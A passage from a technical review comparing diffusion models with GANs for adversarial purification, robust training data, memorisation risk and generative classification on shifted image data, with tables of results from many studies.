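That comparison makes the noise seem more protective than it is. The attacker coordinates the changes across all 3,072 values in the image, while the noise points in a random direction. A perturbation that uses the full budget everywhere has a length of 3.5, so after noising it shifts the image by

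0.95 × 3.5 / 0.32 ≈ 10

standard deviations along its own direction. Anyone who had both the clean and the attacked image could almost always work out which of them lay under the noise. The noise doesn't erase the perturbation, and the protection depends on how the denoiser and the classifier respond to what remains.

Adding more noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image. In one of the 2022 tests, raising the noise level from 0.075 to 0.1 on DiffPure's scale increased robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.0% to 89.0%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found the same trade-off with a stronger attack. As they added noise, clean accuracy kept falling, while robust accuracy rose until about step 200 and then fell.

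### The 2022 comparison on faces

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with GAN purifiers on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality face photographs. They attacked two classifiers, one for eyeglasses and one for smiles, with a budget of 16/255. The GAN purifiers used StyleGAN2, a much stronger generator than Defense-GAN's. These purifiers found the latent code with a search, with an encoder network that estimates it in one pass, or with an encoder followed by a search.

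| Purifier | Eyeglasses: clean accuracy | Eyeglasses: robust accuracy | Smiling: clean accuracy | Smiling: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, search | 97.8% | 10.8% | 93.5% | 3.4% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder and search | 99.4% | 26.4% | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder | 94.0% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 40.4% |
| DiffPure | 93.8% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 59.1% |

DiffPure had the best robust accuracy on both tasks, by 16 and 19 points. It lost some clean accuracy on smiles, which are harder to classify than glasses. This was strong evidence for diffusion at the time, but later work showed that this type of test greatly overstates DiffPure's robustness.

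The table also shows that the GAN purifiers differed more from each other than the best of them did from DiffPure. Those that searched for a close match had high accuracy on clean images but gave almost no protection against attacks. A variational autoencoder in the same comparison scored 99.4% on clean images of the eyeglasses task and 0% on attacked ones. These models probably copied the perturbation along with the face, as Defense-GAN did when its search ran too long. Missing modes can't explain the failures, since a purifier with 99% clean accuracy has evidently kept the glasses.

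### Why early tests overstated robustness

An attack normally relies on the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change each pixel. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes defences that obscure this gradient through non-differentiable operations, randomness, or many repeated network evaluations. Such a defence can look robust because the test misses harmful perturbations that exist. Researchers therefore use adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. Even then, the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack may lower it.

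DiffPure draws fresh noise each time it runs, so the gradient changes from run to run. It also applies its network many times in a row, and computing an exact gradient in the ordinary way requires storing the intermediate results of every step, which can take more memory than a graphics processor has.

To work around the memory problem, Nie and colleagues used BPDA for the comparison on faces, which approximates gradients by treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. Elsewhere they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and is exact only if the numerical solver is exact. In both tests, they averaged over repeated random runs.

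They also ran an attack that uses no gradients, to check whether DiffPure was hiding them. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 85.4% against this attack and 70.6% against the attack with adjoint gradients, which they took as evidence that it wasn't. But the result shows only that the attack worked better with their gradients than with none, and more accurate gradients could still lower the accuracy further.

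### What stronger tests found

When Lee and Kim computed gradients directly through a shortened denoising chain, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 46.8%. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used the exact gradient of the full chain, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, did the same and evaluated each attacked image over 50 purification runs to reduce the effect of chance.

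| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | BPDA | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Direct, shortened chain | 46.8% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | 41.8% |

Each test used only about 510 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the classifiers may not all have been the same size. The last three figures therefore nearly agree. The large drop came from replacing the approximate gradients used in 2022. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% for a standard classifier that had scored 40.9% in 2022. They used only 100 images, so the 22% has a standard error of about 4 points.

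In 2022 DiffPure appeared to beat the best comparable adversarially trained classifier on CIFAR-10 by 5 points, but in the 2023 tests it trailed an adversarially trained classifier by 19 points. Lee and Kim also found that adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier reduced its robustness from 69.0% to 58.2%, although the 2022 tests had shown a benefit from combining them. Purification still has an advantage over adversarial training against kinds of attack not used in training. Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model specifically to remove adversarial perturbations, and it was much more robust than adversarial training against such attacks. It was also about 4 points more robust than DiffPure on average.

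Other purifiers lost even more accuracy. *TARO* (2026) re-tested two versions of CLIPure, which purifies images by optimisation, one of them with a diffusion-based objective. Their reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% both fell to 0% when the missing part of the gradient was restored. Tests with exact gradients are now common for new purifiers, including *AMRM-Pure* (2026).

Du and colleagues also tested purifiers under distribution shift, using a simpler diffusion purifier than DiffPure. A CIFAR-10 classifier had 35.5% robust accuracy when the purifier was trained on CIFAR-10, and 37.9% when it was trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With a purifier trained on food images, robust accuracy fell to 7.7%, though clean accuracy was still 82.8%. A diffusion purifier thus depends heavily on training images similar to those it protects, and testing on clean images would barely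 reveal a mismatch.

### Randomness and compression

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) examined where the remaining protection comes from and found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, the average distance increased from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly weakens perturbations by smoothing them.

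Much of the apparent protection came from the random noise. When Liu and Wei used the same noise to design the attack and to test it, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. They cite another group that also controlled the noise and measured 16.8%. The most harmful perturbations for two different draws of noise have a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over many draws raises the correlation with the most harmful perturbation for a given draw to 0.17, so an attack that uses averages is still far from optimal for the noise used in the test.

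Results with deterministic samplers fit this account. Nie and colleagues found that replacing the random denoising steps with deterministic ones cut robust accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%. When Li and colleagues attacked with better gradients, robust accuracy was 45.8% with random steps and 41.2% with deterministic ones. Most of the advantage that Nie and colleagues measured in 2022 evidently came from the weakness of their attack.

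Whether 42% or 24% is the right figure depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who can't predict the defender's random numbers faces conditions similar to those Du and colleagues tested. The 24% figure measures the protection that would remain if the attacker knew the noise. Liu and Wei consider only this part genuine robustness and expect better attacks to erode the rest.

They explain the genuine part by compression. For a purifier f with its noise held fixed, the compression rate is

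‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

averaged over small random changes η. A rate of 0.25 means that two slightly different images come out a quarter as far apart as they went in, which leaves less room for a perturbation to push an image into another class.

| Noise steps | Compression rate | Robust accuracy with known noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
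| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

The relationship held across three ways of sampling from the diffusion model, but it gives no particular reason to prefer diffusion to a GAN. A GAN purifier that maps many similar inputs to nearly the same face also compresses them, and the generator that always draws the same 8 has a compression rate of zero. In Liu and Wei's analysis, diffusion models compress changes that lead away from realistic images but largely preserve changes from one realistic image to another. Defense-GAN also has this limitation with changes between realistic images.

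### Have GAN purifiers faced equally hard tests?

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested Defense-GAN on handwritten digits. It showed that the generator can make images that closely resemble a given digit but that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect search of the generator's outputs would return such an image unchanged, so even a perfect Defense-GAN would fail on it. The real search is imperfect and often alters the image, and an attack on the whole system succeeded only 45% of the time.

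That attack used BPDA, the approximation that later made DiffPure look far too strong, so a more exact attack might succeed more often against Defense-GAN. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) used a different kind of attack and also had less success against Defense-GAN than against other defences. The paper suggests that the generator may be the reason, but also notes that Defense-GAN was very slow to query. Neither result is comparable with DiffPure's, because digits are much easier to classify than the photographs in CIFAR-10.

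The comparison on faces also used BPDA against the GAN purifiers. BPDA's strength depends on the purifier, so using it against every method does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that BPDA works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image, and much less well against diffusion purifiers, which change it substantially. By the same logic, BPDA was probably a harder test for the GANs that copied their input closely than for DiffPure.

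Lee and Kim re-tested five defences, none based on a GAN, with better gradients, and Du and colleagues re-tested diffusion and energy-based purifiers. DiffPure probably still leads the GANs that used a search. BPDA already defeated the search-only version on 89% of the eyeglasses images, and a stronger attack can't raise the remaining 11%, so DiffPure would have to fall below 11% to lose its lead.

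The encoder-only GAN came closer to DiffPure, trailing it by 16 and 19 points. But on CIFAR-10, DiffPure lost 35 points when Lee and Kim replaced BPDA with better gradients. The GAN might lose as much or more, particularly since it works in one pass and its exact gradient is easy to compute. Until both are tested that way on the same face images, the 2022 ranking is weak evidence that diffusion models purify better than the best GANs.

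### Perturbing the generators themselves

An attacker may also target a generator rather than a classifier, so that the generated image is wrong. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) studied this for image editing, in which a model changes a photograph to follow a text prompt. Latent diffusion models compress the photograph with an encoder, denoise the compressed version, and decode the result. The study tested three versions of Stable Diffusion and a related model, InstructPix2Pix, with perturbations aimed at different parts of each model.

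The denoising network was generally the most sensitive part. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a score for how well the output matched the prompt fell from 34.7 to 29.9 when the perturbation targeted this network, compared with 33.8 when it targeted the encoder and 34.2 with random noise. Targeting the network also made the squared difference from the edit of the clean photograph about 2.3 times as large as with random noise. The perturbation budget was larger than the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 classifiers, so these figures don't show how the models respond to fainter changes.

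Even random noise changed the edited images considerably. Their PSNR against the edit of the clean photograph was 15.5 dB, although they still matched the prompt almost as well. Many different pictures can satisfy one prompt, so a different output isn't necessarily worse. In CT reconstruction, where there is one correct image, the same amount of change would be a serious error.

The study compared diffusion models only with each other, so it can't show whether a GAN editor would be more or less sensitive. Badger's test of a small GAN doesn't show this either, because it perturbed the latent code rather than an input photograph.

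## Does diffusion-generated training data make classifiers more robust than GAN data?

Besides purifying images just before classification, a generator can supply extra images for adversarial training. The trained classifier then runs without a generator or random noise, so its robust accuracy is easier to measure than DiffPure's. The evidence favours diffusion over GANs more clearly here than in purification, though most of it comes from 32 × 32 pixel photographs.

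### How generated images enter adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for classifier weights θ that solve

minimise over θ:  E[ max over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the most harmful perturbation δ within the budget. Training approximates this search with perhaps ten small gradient steps for each image x with label y, then adjusts the classifier to label the perturbed image correctly.

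This kind of training needs a lot of data. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. Adding 500,000 real photographs from another collection to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images removed the overfitting and raised one classifier's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 63.1%.

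Extra real photographs often don't exist, so Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used generated ones. They took a generator and an ordinary classifier, both trained on the original 50,000 images. The generator made a million new images, and the ordinary classifier labelled them. Adversarial training then minimised a weighted sum:

α · (adversarial loss on real images) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss on generated images)

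Generated images help even though the generator learned from the same 50,000 images, because adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer constant in a small region around each training image, and generated images add regions that the original set didn't cover. Even very poor images can help a little. When Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew blurry images from it, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

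### From missing modes to gaps in the classifier

Gowal and colleagues proved that generated data works as well as real data for training a classifier of unlimited capacity if the labels are correct on realistic images, the generator does not produce images that fool the labelling classifier, and the generator has some chance of producing every kind of realistic image. A classifier of limited capacity also needs the generated images to appear in the right proportions.

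A generator with missing modes breaks the coverage condition. Suppose 1% of real photographs show a ship from the front, and the generator never produces such a picture. With α = 0.3, these ships make up only 0.3% of the weighted training data, so errors on them count for less in the training loss than they would without any generated images.

Gowal and colleagues tested the effect of coverage by treating BigGAN's output as real data. They trained classifiers on 99% blurry Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images, and varied how many of the ten classes that 1% included. Robust accuracy on new BigGAN images rose with the number of classes. With all ten, the largest classifier's robust accuracy was 17 points higher than the smallest's, so a large classifier can partly make up for poor images if every class is present.

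### The 2021 comparisons

Gowal and colleagues then compared four generators on real CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each generator, they trained the same convolutional classifier on real images and a million generated ones, tuning the mix separately. The coverage column gives the share of test images that were the closest match to at least one of 10,000 generated images.

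| Extra images | FID | Coverage | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.4% |
| Blurry Gaussian images | 117.6 | 12% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE (variational autoencoder) | 26.4 | 34% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 39% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 48% | 58.2% |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.2 | 49% | 60.7% |

DDPM's lead of 2.6 points over StyleGAN2 is unlikely to be due to chance, since ten repeated runs without generated data had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. StyleGAN2 had the better FID and almost the same coverage, so neither measure explains the gap well.

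The BigGAN and DDPM results also appear in the paper by Rebuffi and colleagues, an earlier version of the same research, so they don't count as independent confirmation. That paper also includes results for CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with part of another. CutMix reached 57.5% without a generator, better than BigGAN and close to StyleGAN2.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) provides independent evidence by comparing DDPM-type models with a leading GAN on each of three datasets.

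| Robust accuracy | Attack budget | No generated images | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.1% | 52.5% (StyleGAN) | 60.6% |
| CelebA faces | 8/255 | 60.2% | 63.1% (StyleFormer) | 63.4% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 2/255 | 28.1% | 28.2% (BigGAN) | 28.4% |

Diffusion data beat GAN data by 8 points on CIFAR-10, but its leads of 0.3 and 0.2 points on the other datasets are small enough to be due to chance. Neither generator helped much on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues also found a modest benefit on ImageNet, where DDPM images raised robust accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3% under a perturbation budget of 4/255.

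StyleGAN images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points in one study and lowered it by 0.6 in the other. The studies trained their classifiers differently and may have used different versions of StyleGAN. Gowal and colleagues found that the best mix of real and generated images depended on the generator, whereas Sehwag and colleagues report a single weight of 0.4 for the real images. A weight that suits diffusion images may overweight GAN images, so part of the 8-point gap could come from tuning.

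### ARC: telling images apart after perturbation

Sehwag and colleagues also worked out when robustness learned on generated images should carry over to real ones. They define a classifier's robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. For any classifier,

|robustness on real images − robustness on generated images| ≤ W

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images of the same class, which is the plain average distance between paired images under the best pairing. If a real and a generated image are 0.1 apart, and the nearest misclassified image is 0.5 from the generated one, then the nearest misclassified image to the real one is between 0.4 and 0.6 away. Averaging over all the pairs gives the bound.

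W is hard to compute from samples, so they proposed a substitute called ARC. It uses a discriminator that tries to separate real from generated images after an attacker has perturbed them to confuse it. With A(ε) for the best accuracy any discriminator can reach against perturbations of size ε,

ARC = ∫ (A(ε) − ½) dε

with the integral running from zero upwards. In a one-dimensional example, every real image is the number 0 and every generated one is 1. The discriminator is always right until ε reaches 0.5, when the attacker can move both numbers to the midpoint and accuracy falls to 50%. ARC is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the generated images were at 0.1 instead, ARC would be 0.025. An ordinary discriminator would be 100% accurate in both cases, so its accuracy wouldn't show which generator was closer. Real generators pose the same problem, and even a four-layer network could separate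 nearly all of their images from real ones.

Sehwag and colleagues tested ARC by training a small convolutional classifier on a million images from each of seven generators, with no real images, and attacking it on the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (diffusion) | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
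| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

The "Diff" in two of the GANs' names does not refer to diffusion. ARC ranked all seven in the right order, which would happen by chance once in 5,040 tries. FID ranked StyleGAN first and WGAN-ALP last, although WGAN-ALP was the third most useful. The feature statistics behind FID contain little information about how far an image must move to pass for a real one, which is the kind of distance adversarial training depends on.

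The DDPM images also beat the 50,000 real training images, which gave 48.7%, presumably because there were 20 times as many DDPM images. However, the theorem shows only that W is at least four times ARC, so a low ARC doesn't guarantee that the two distributions are close. The test also covered only one dataset and one diffusion model.

### Small transformers and corrupted images

*GenFormer* (Oehri, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) later compared stronger GANs with three diffusion-type models. Its aim was to train vision transformers on small datasets, which usually have too few examples for them. The researchers added 100,000 generated images to CIFAR-10 and trained a small transformer, DeiT-Ti, with ordinary rather than adversarial training. They measured its error on clean test images and on images with corruptions such as blur and noise.

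| Extra images | FID | Clean error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.5 | 23.0 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 1.85 | 6.5 | 17.1 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 2.42 | 6.4 | 15.4 |
| ReACGAN | 3.87 | 6.0 | 15.5 |
| StyleGAN2 | 6.96 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
| BigGAN | 14.73 | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| PFGM++ (a relative of diffusion) | 1.74 | 4.1 | 12.5 |
| EDM-G++ (diffusion) | 1.64 | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| EDM (diffusion) | 1.79 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

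Every diffusion model beat every GAN. The same was true when the transformer trained on generated images first and real ones afterwards. StyleGAN-XL and EDM are the most informative comparison because both date from 2022 and their FIDs are nearly equal. Neither age nor image quality, at least as measured by FID, explains why StyleGAN-XL's clean error was 6.5 and EDM's was 4.0. A difference in variety might explain it, since StyleGAN-XL has lower recall on CIFAR-10. Among the GANs, a better FID went with a slightly worse classifier.

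Adding generated images also adds training steps, so Oehri and colleagues trained DeiT-Ti for longer on the real images alone. After 1,350 passes through the data instead of 300, its clean error was 5.5 and its corruption error 14.4, both slightly better than with any GAN's images. The runs with generated images took about as many steps as 900 passes over the real images, so the GAN images may have added little beyond longer training, although the diffusion images clearly added more.

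The benefit also depends on the classifier. EDM images cut DeiT-Ti's error on CIFAR-10.1, a harder set of new test photographs, from 22.2 to 9.8. They cut the error of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, only from 11.2 to 10.1, and its corruption error only from 15.1 to 14.6.

### Newer diffusion models in adversarial training

Since 2021, developers have improved their results by switching to better diffusion models. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) replaced DDPM with EDM and reached 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 million images. The best earlier result without outside data was 66.1%, which used 100 million DDPM images and a classifier of the same size.

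A smaller classifier trained with one million EDM images roughly matched the 63.4% robust accuracy that Gowal and colleagues had reached with 100 million DDPM images. One million DDPM images had given 60.7%. Switching from DDPM to EDM therefore raised robust accuracy about as much as switching from StyleGAN2 to DDPM, although the training procedure changed too. Comparing a new diffusion model with an old GAN can easily exaggerate the effect of the training objective.

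FID seems more useful for comparing similar generators than for comparing different types. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained classifiers on image sets whose FIDs ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65, partly because the number of sampling steps varied. Summarizing such work, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that better images make adversarial training more efficient, while poor ones limit the benefit of adding more images. It also reports that robust accuracy plateaus near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too.

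Diffusion images are now standard in training robust classifiers. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) add between 1 million and 50 million of them for CIFAR-10. They also train the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the diffusion model, which further improves both clean and robust accuracy. Their main experiments use no GAN images, so these results don't show how a recent GAN such as R3GAN would perform.

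Generated data has been less important for other kinds of robustness. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), all the top models for adversarial robustness on the RobustBench leaderboard use generated images, but the top models for corrupted images rely only on rule-based changes to real images.

### Brain tumours and faces in pain

Akbar, Larsson and colleagues (2024), in *Brain tumor segmentation using synthetic MR images*, compared four GANs with a diffusion model on a task where hospitals can't easily share real data. Each generator produced brain scans and outlines of the tumour. The researchers trained two networks, a U-Net and a Swin transformer, to outline tumours and tested them on real scans from 56 people. The Dice score measures how much a network's outline overlaps with the correct one, and 1 is perfect.

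| Dice score | U-Net, 313 patients | U-Net, 1,195 patients | Swin, 313 patients | Swin, 1,195 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Diffusion images only | 0.730 | 0.711 | 0.684 | 0.729 |
| StyleGAN2 images only | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.629 | 0.652 |
| Real and diffusion images | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.694 | 0.760 |
| Real and StyleGAN2 images | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.702 | 0.756 |

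The number of patients refers to the data used to train the generators. With generated images alone, diffusion did best in all four settings, and StyleGAN2 was the best GAN. When the real images were included, at least one GAN equalled or beat diffusion in every setting.

Tuning clearly affected the results. StyleGAN1 images from the smaller dataset gave the U-Net a Dice score of only 0.089, because Akbar and colleagues couldn't find good settings for that model. The project took more than 2,000 days of computing on one graphics processor, and they estimate that a full search could have taken ten times as long. The test patients also came from the same collections as the training patients, so the study measures how useful the images are for training, not how well the networks perform on patients from a new hospital.

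A study of pain recognition does involve a shift from generated faces to real ones. In *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*, El Othmani and Naouali (2026) trained a network on 50,000 generated examples to rate pain from 0 to 10. They used unlabelled real recordings to help it adapt, but no labelled recordings of real pain. They then replaced the generator and kept the rest of the system the same.

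| Generator | FID | Average error on real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 42.3 | 0.89 |
| StyleGAN | 61.2 | 1.05 |
| Variational autoencoder | 78.4 | 1.14 |

Diffusion data reduced the error by 15% compared with StyleGAN data. Holding the pain-rating network fixed makes this comparison better controlled than most, but the diffusion images were also closer to real ones as measured by FID, so a better-trained GAN might have narrowed the gap. The generator comparison has no error bars, and the real faces belong to only 25 people. The variety of the examples mattered more than the choice of generator. When the diffusion model produced faces of a single ethnicity, the error rose to 1.28, worse than with the full StyleGAN set.

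### Memorisation

The U-Net trained only on diffusion-generated images from 313 patients did as well as one trained on real scans, which made Akbar and colleagues suspicious. For 100 generated images from each model, they found the most similar training image. The GAN images were about as close to the training set as real test images were, but many of the diffusion images were near-copies, so the U-Net had in effect been trained partly on the original scans.

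Both the GAN and diffusion objectives can, in principle, lead to copying. With a finite training set, the distribution that minimises the loss consists of the training images, so a model produces new images only because its network doesn't fit that distribution perfectly. A GAN learns from its training images only indirectly. This makes omissions easy, but it also limits copying, as *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) points out.

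*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) measured copying by training 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. The models generated about a million images, which included copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. The study also tried to detect whether a given image had been used in training. With false alarms held at 1%, the detection rate rose from 7% to nearly 100% as FID improved. The models with better FIDs had also trained for longer, so image quality may not be the cause. The easiest images to detect looked very unlike the rest of the dataset, which is a privacy concern for patients with rare conditions.

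GANs also copy training images. *Iterative Ensemble Training with Anti-Gradient Control for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) cites work in which GANs trained on faces occasionally reproduced faces from the training set, and *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) notes that FID favours GANs that memorise. However, the survey *U Can't Gen This?* (2024) reports that GANs are substantially less prone to memorisation than diffusion models. The two families reproduce many of the same images, so some images seem easy to memorise whatever the training objective. Model size may explain part of the difference, since *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* points to a comparison in which the diffusion model had 1.6 billion parameters, far more than the GANs.

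Copying of training images probably doesn't explain diffusion's lead over GANs in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, because a copy adds no new region of image space where the classifier can learn to be robust. Gowal and colleagues checked whether generated images lay closer to the training set than to the test set. For DDPM, 29.3% had their nearest neighbour in the training set and 29.2% in the test set, compared with 28.1% and 27.2% for StyleGAN2. By that measure, the GAN showed slightly more sign of memorisation. The risk of copying is greater on small medical datasets, where a high score for diffusion images is weak evidence until someone has checked them for copies.

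## Do diffusion models classify shifted data more reliably?

A generator can also classify images itself, without supplying training data to another network. Diffusion models used this way have done far better than ordinary classifiers on some kinds of shifted data and worse on others. None of the five main studies included a GAN, so they don't show how diffusion models compare with GANs.

### Turning a generator into a classifier

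An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), which measures how probable the image is among images with that label. It then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′)

If all labels are equally common, this means choosing the label under which the image is most probable.

A diffusion model doesn't compute p(x | y) directly. However, if its network receives the label as an input, the denoising loss approximates a bound on −log p(x | y). *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) uses this in a method called Diffusion Classifier. The method adds noise to the image, has the network estimate the noise once for each label, and repeats this for many draws of noise. It chooses the label with the lowest average error:

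argmin over y of E ‖ ε − ε̂(√ᾱₜ x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, t, y) ‖²

Here are invented errors for a photograph of a dog:

| | "Dog" | "Fox" | "Truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw of noise | 0.300 | 0.306 | 0.321 |
| Second draw | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.133 |
| Third draw | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Average | 0.154 | 0.157 | 0.166 |

"Dog" wins because it has the lowest average error, even though "fox" had the lowest error on the third draw. The errors vary much more between draws than between labels, so the method has to test every label on the same draws. If it had tested "dog" only on the first draw and "truck" only on the third, "truck" would have won with an error of 0.044, against 0.300 for "dog".

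Classifying images with a diffusion model takes a lot of computation. Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds to classify one image using ImageNet's 1,000 labels, even though the method dropped unlikely labels early. An autoregressive transformer is simpler to use as a classifier because it can compute an exact p(x | y) by multiplying the probabilities of an image's tokens, which takes one pass through the network per label.

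### Generators trained on web images

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three text-to-image generators as classifiers. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, and Parti is an autoregressive transformer. The 17 out-of-distribution test datasets included sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with noise, blur or rotation. The researchers compared the results with those of 52 discriminative models, several larger models, and 90 people who had classified the images in a laboratory.

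They also measured shape bias, using images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a bottle with the texture of a bear. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape, out of all decisions that follow either the shape or the texture. People average 96%.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the 17 datasets | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 71% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion | 69% | 93% |
| Parti | 58% | 92% |
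| CLIP, one prompt | 55% | 80% |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 71% | 57% |
| ViT-22B (large vision transformer) | 80% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional network) | 56% | 21% |

Imagen and Stable Diffusion came close to human accuracy overall, but Parti was only slightly more accurate than ResNet-50, so being a generative classifier doesn't guarantee high accuracy on shifted data. All three generators were much worse than people at recognising rotated images. Imagen's mistakes matched people's more closely than any other model's did.

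The generators were also trained on far more data than most of the classifiers. Imagen's training set contained 860 million images, about 700 times as many as the standard ImageNet training set. Stable Diffusion was trained on a filtered part of LAION-5B, which contains billions of captioned web images. Such collections include many sketches and drawings, so some of the test images may have been similar to training images.

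CLIP is a better comparison, because it also learned from captioned web images but classifies by matching images to text. It was as accurate as Imagen when it used 80 phrasings of each label, but 16 points less accurate with one phrasing per label, as the generators used. These results don't show that generating images adds robustness beyond what web data provides.

The high shape bias may come partly from the noise in diffusion training, which hides fine texture before overall shape. When Jaini and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 on images with this kind of noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. But its accuracy on the 17 datasets fell from 56% to 43%, so a more human-like shape bias didn't make it more robust. Noise can't be the only cause, since Parti was trained without diffusion and has a shape bias of 92%.

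### Diffusion trained only on ImageNet

A fairer test gives both kinds of classifier the same training data. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* did this with DiT, a diffusion transformer trained only on ImageNet.

The test was for effective robustness, which means accuracy on shifted data well above what a model's in-distribution accuracy would predict. The prediction is based on discriminative classifiers trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy on shifted photographs is strongly correlated with their accuracy on ordinary ones.

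| Accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 65.5% | 4.7% | 39.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 81.2% | 69.6% | 20.8% | 39.9% |
| DiT, 256 × 256 pixels | 77.5% | 64.6% | 20.0% | 32.1% |
| DiT, 512 × 512 pixels | 79.1% | 66.7% | 30.2% | 33.9% |

On ImageNet-A, DiT scored 15 to 25 points above the trend. It had no such advantage on ImageNetV2, a newer set of similar photographs, or on ObjectNet, where ResNet-101 was more accurate.

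The way researchers built ImageNet-A may explain the difference. They selected photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so that model scores 0% on the dataset. Other discriminative classifiers probably share many of ResNet-50's weaknesses, while a diffusion classifier tends to make different mistakes. DiT's lead on ImageNet-A is therefore weaker evidence of general robustness than it appears.

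### Five shifts with models trained from scratch

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for generative classifiers. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained all the classifiers in their main comparison from scratch, using diffusion models as the generative classifiers for images and autoregressive transformers for text.

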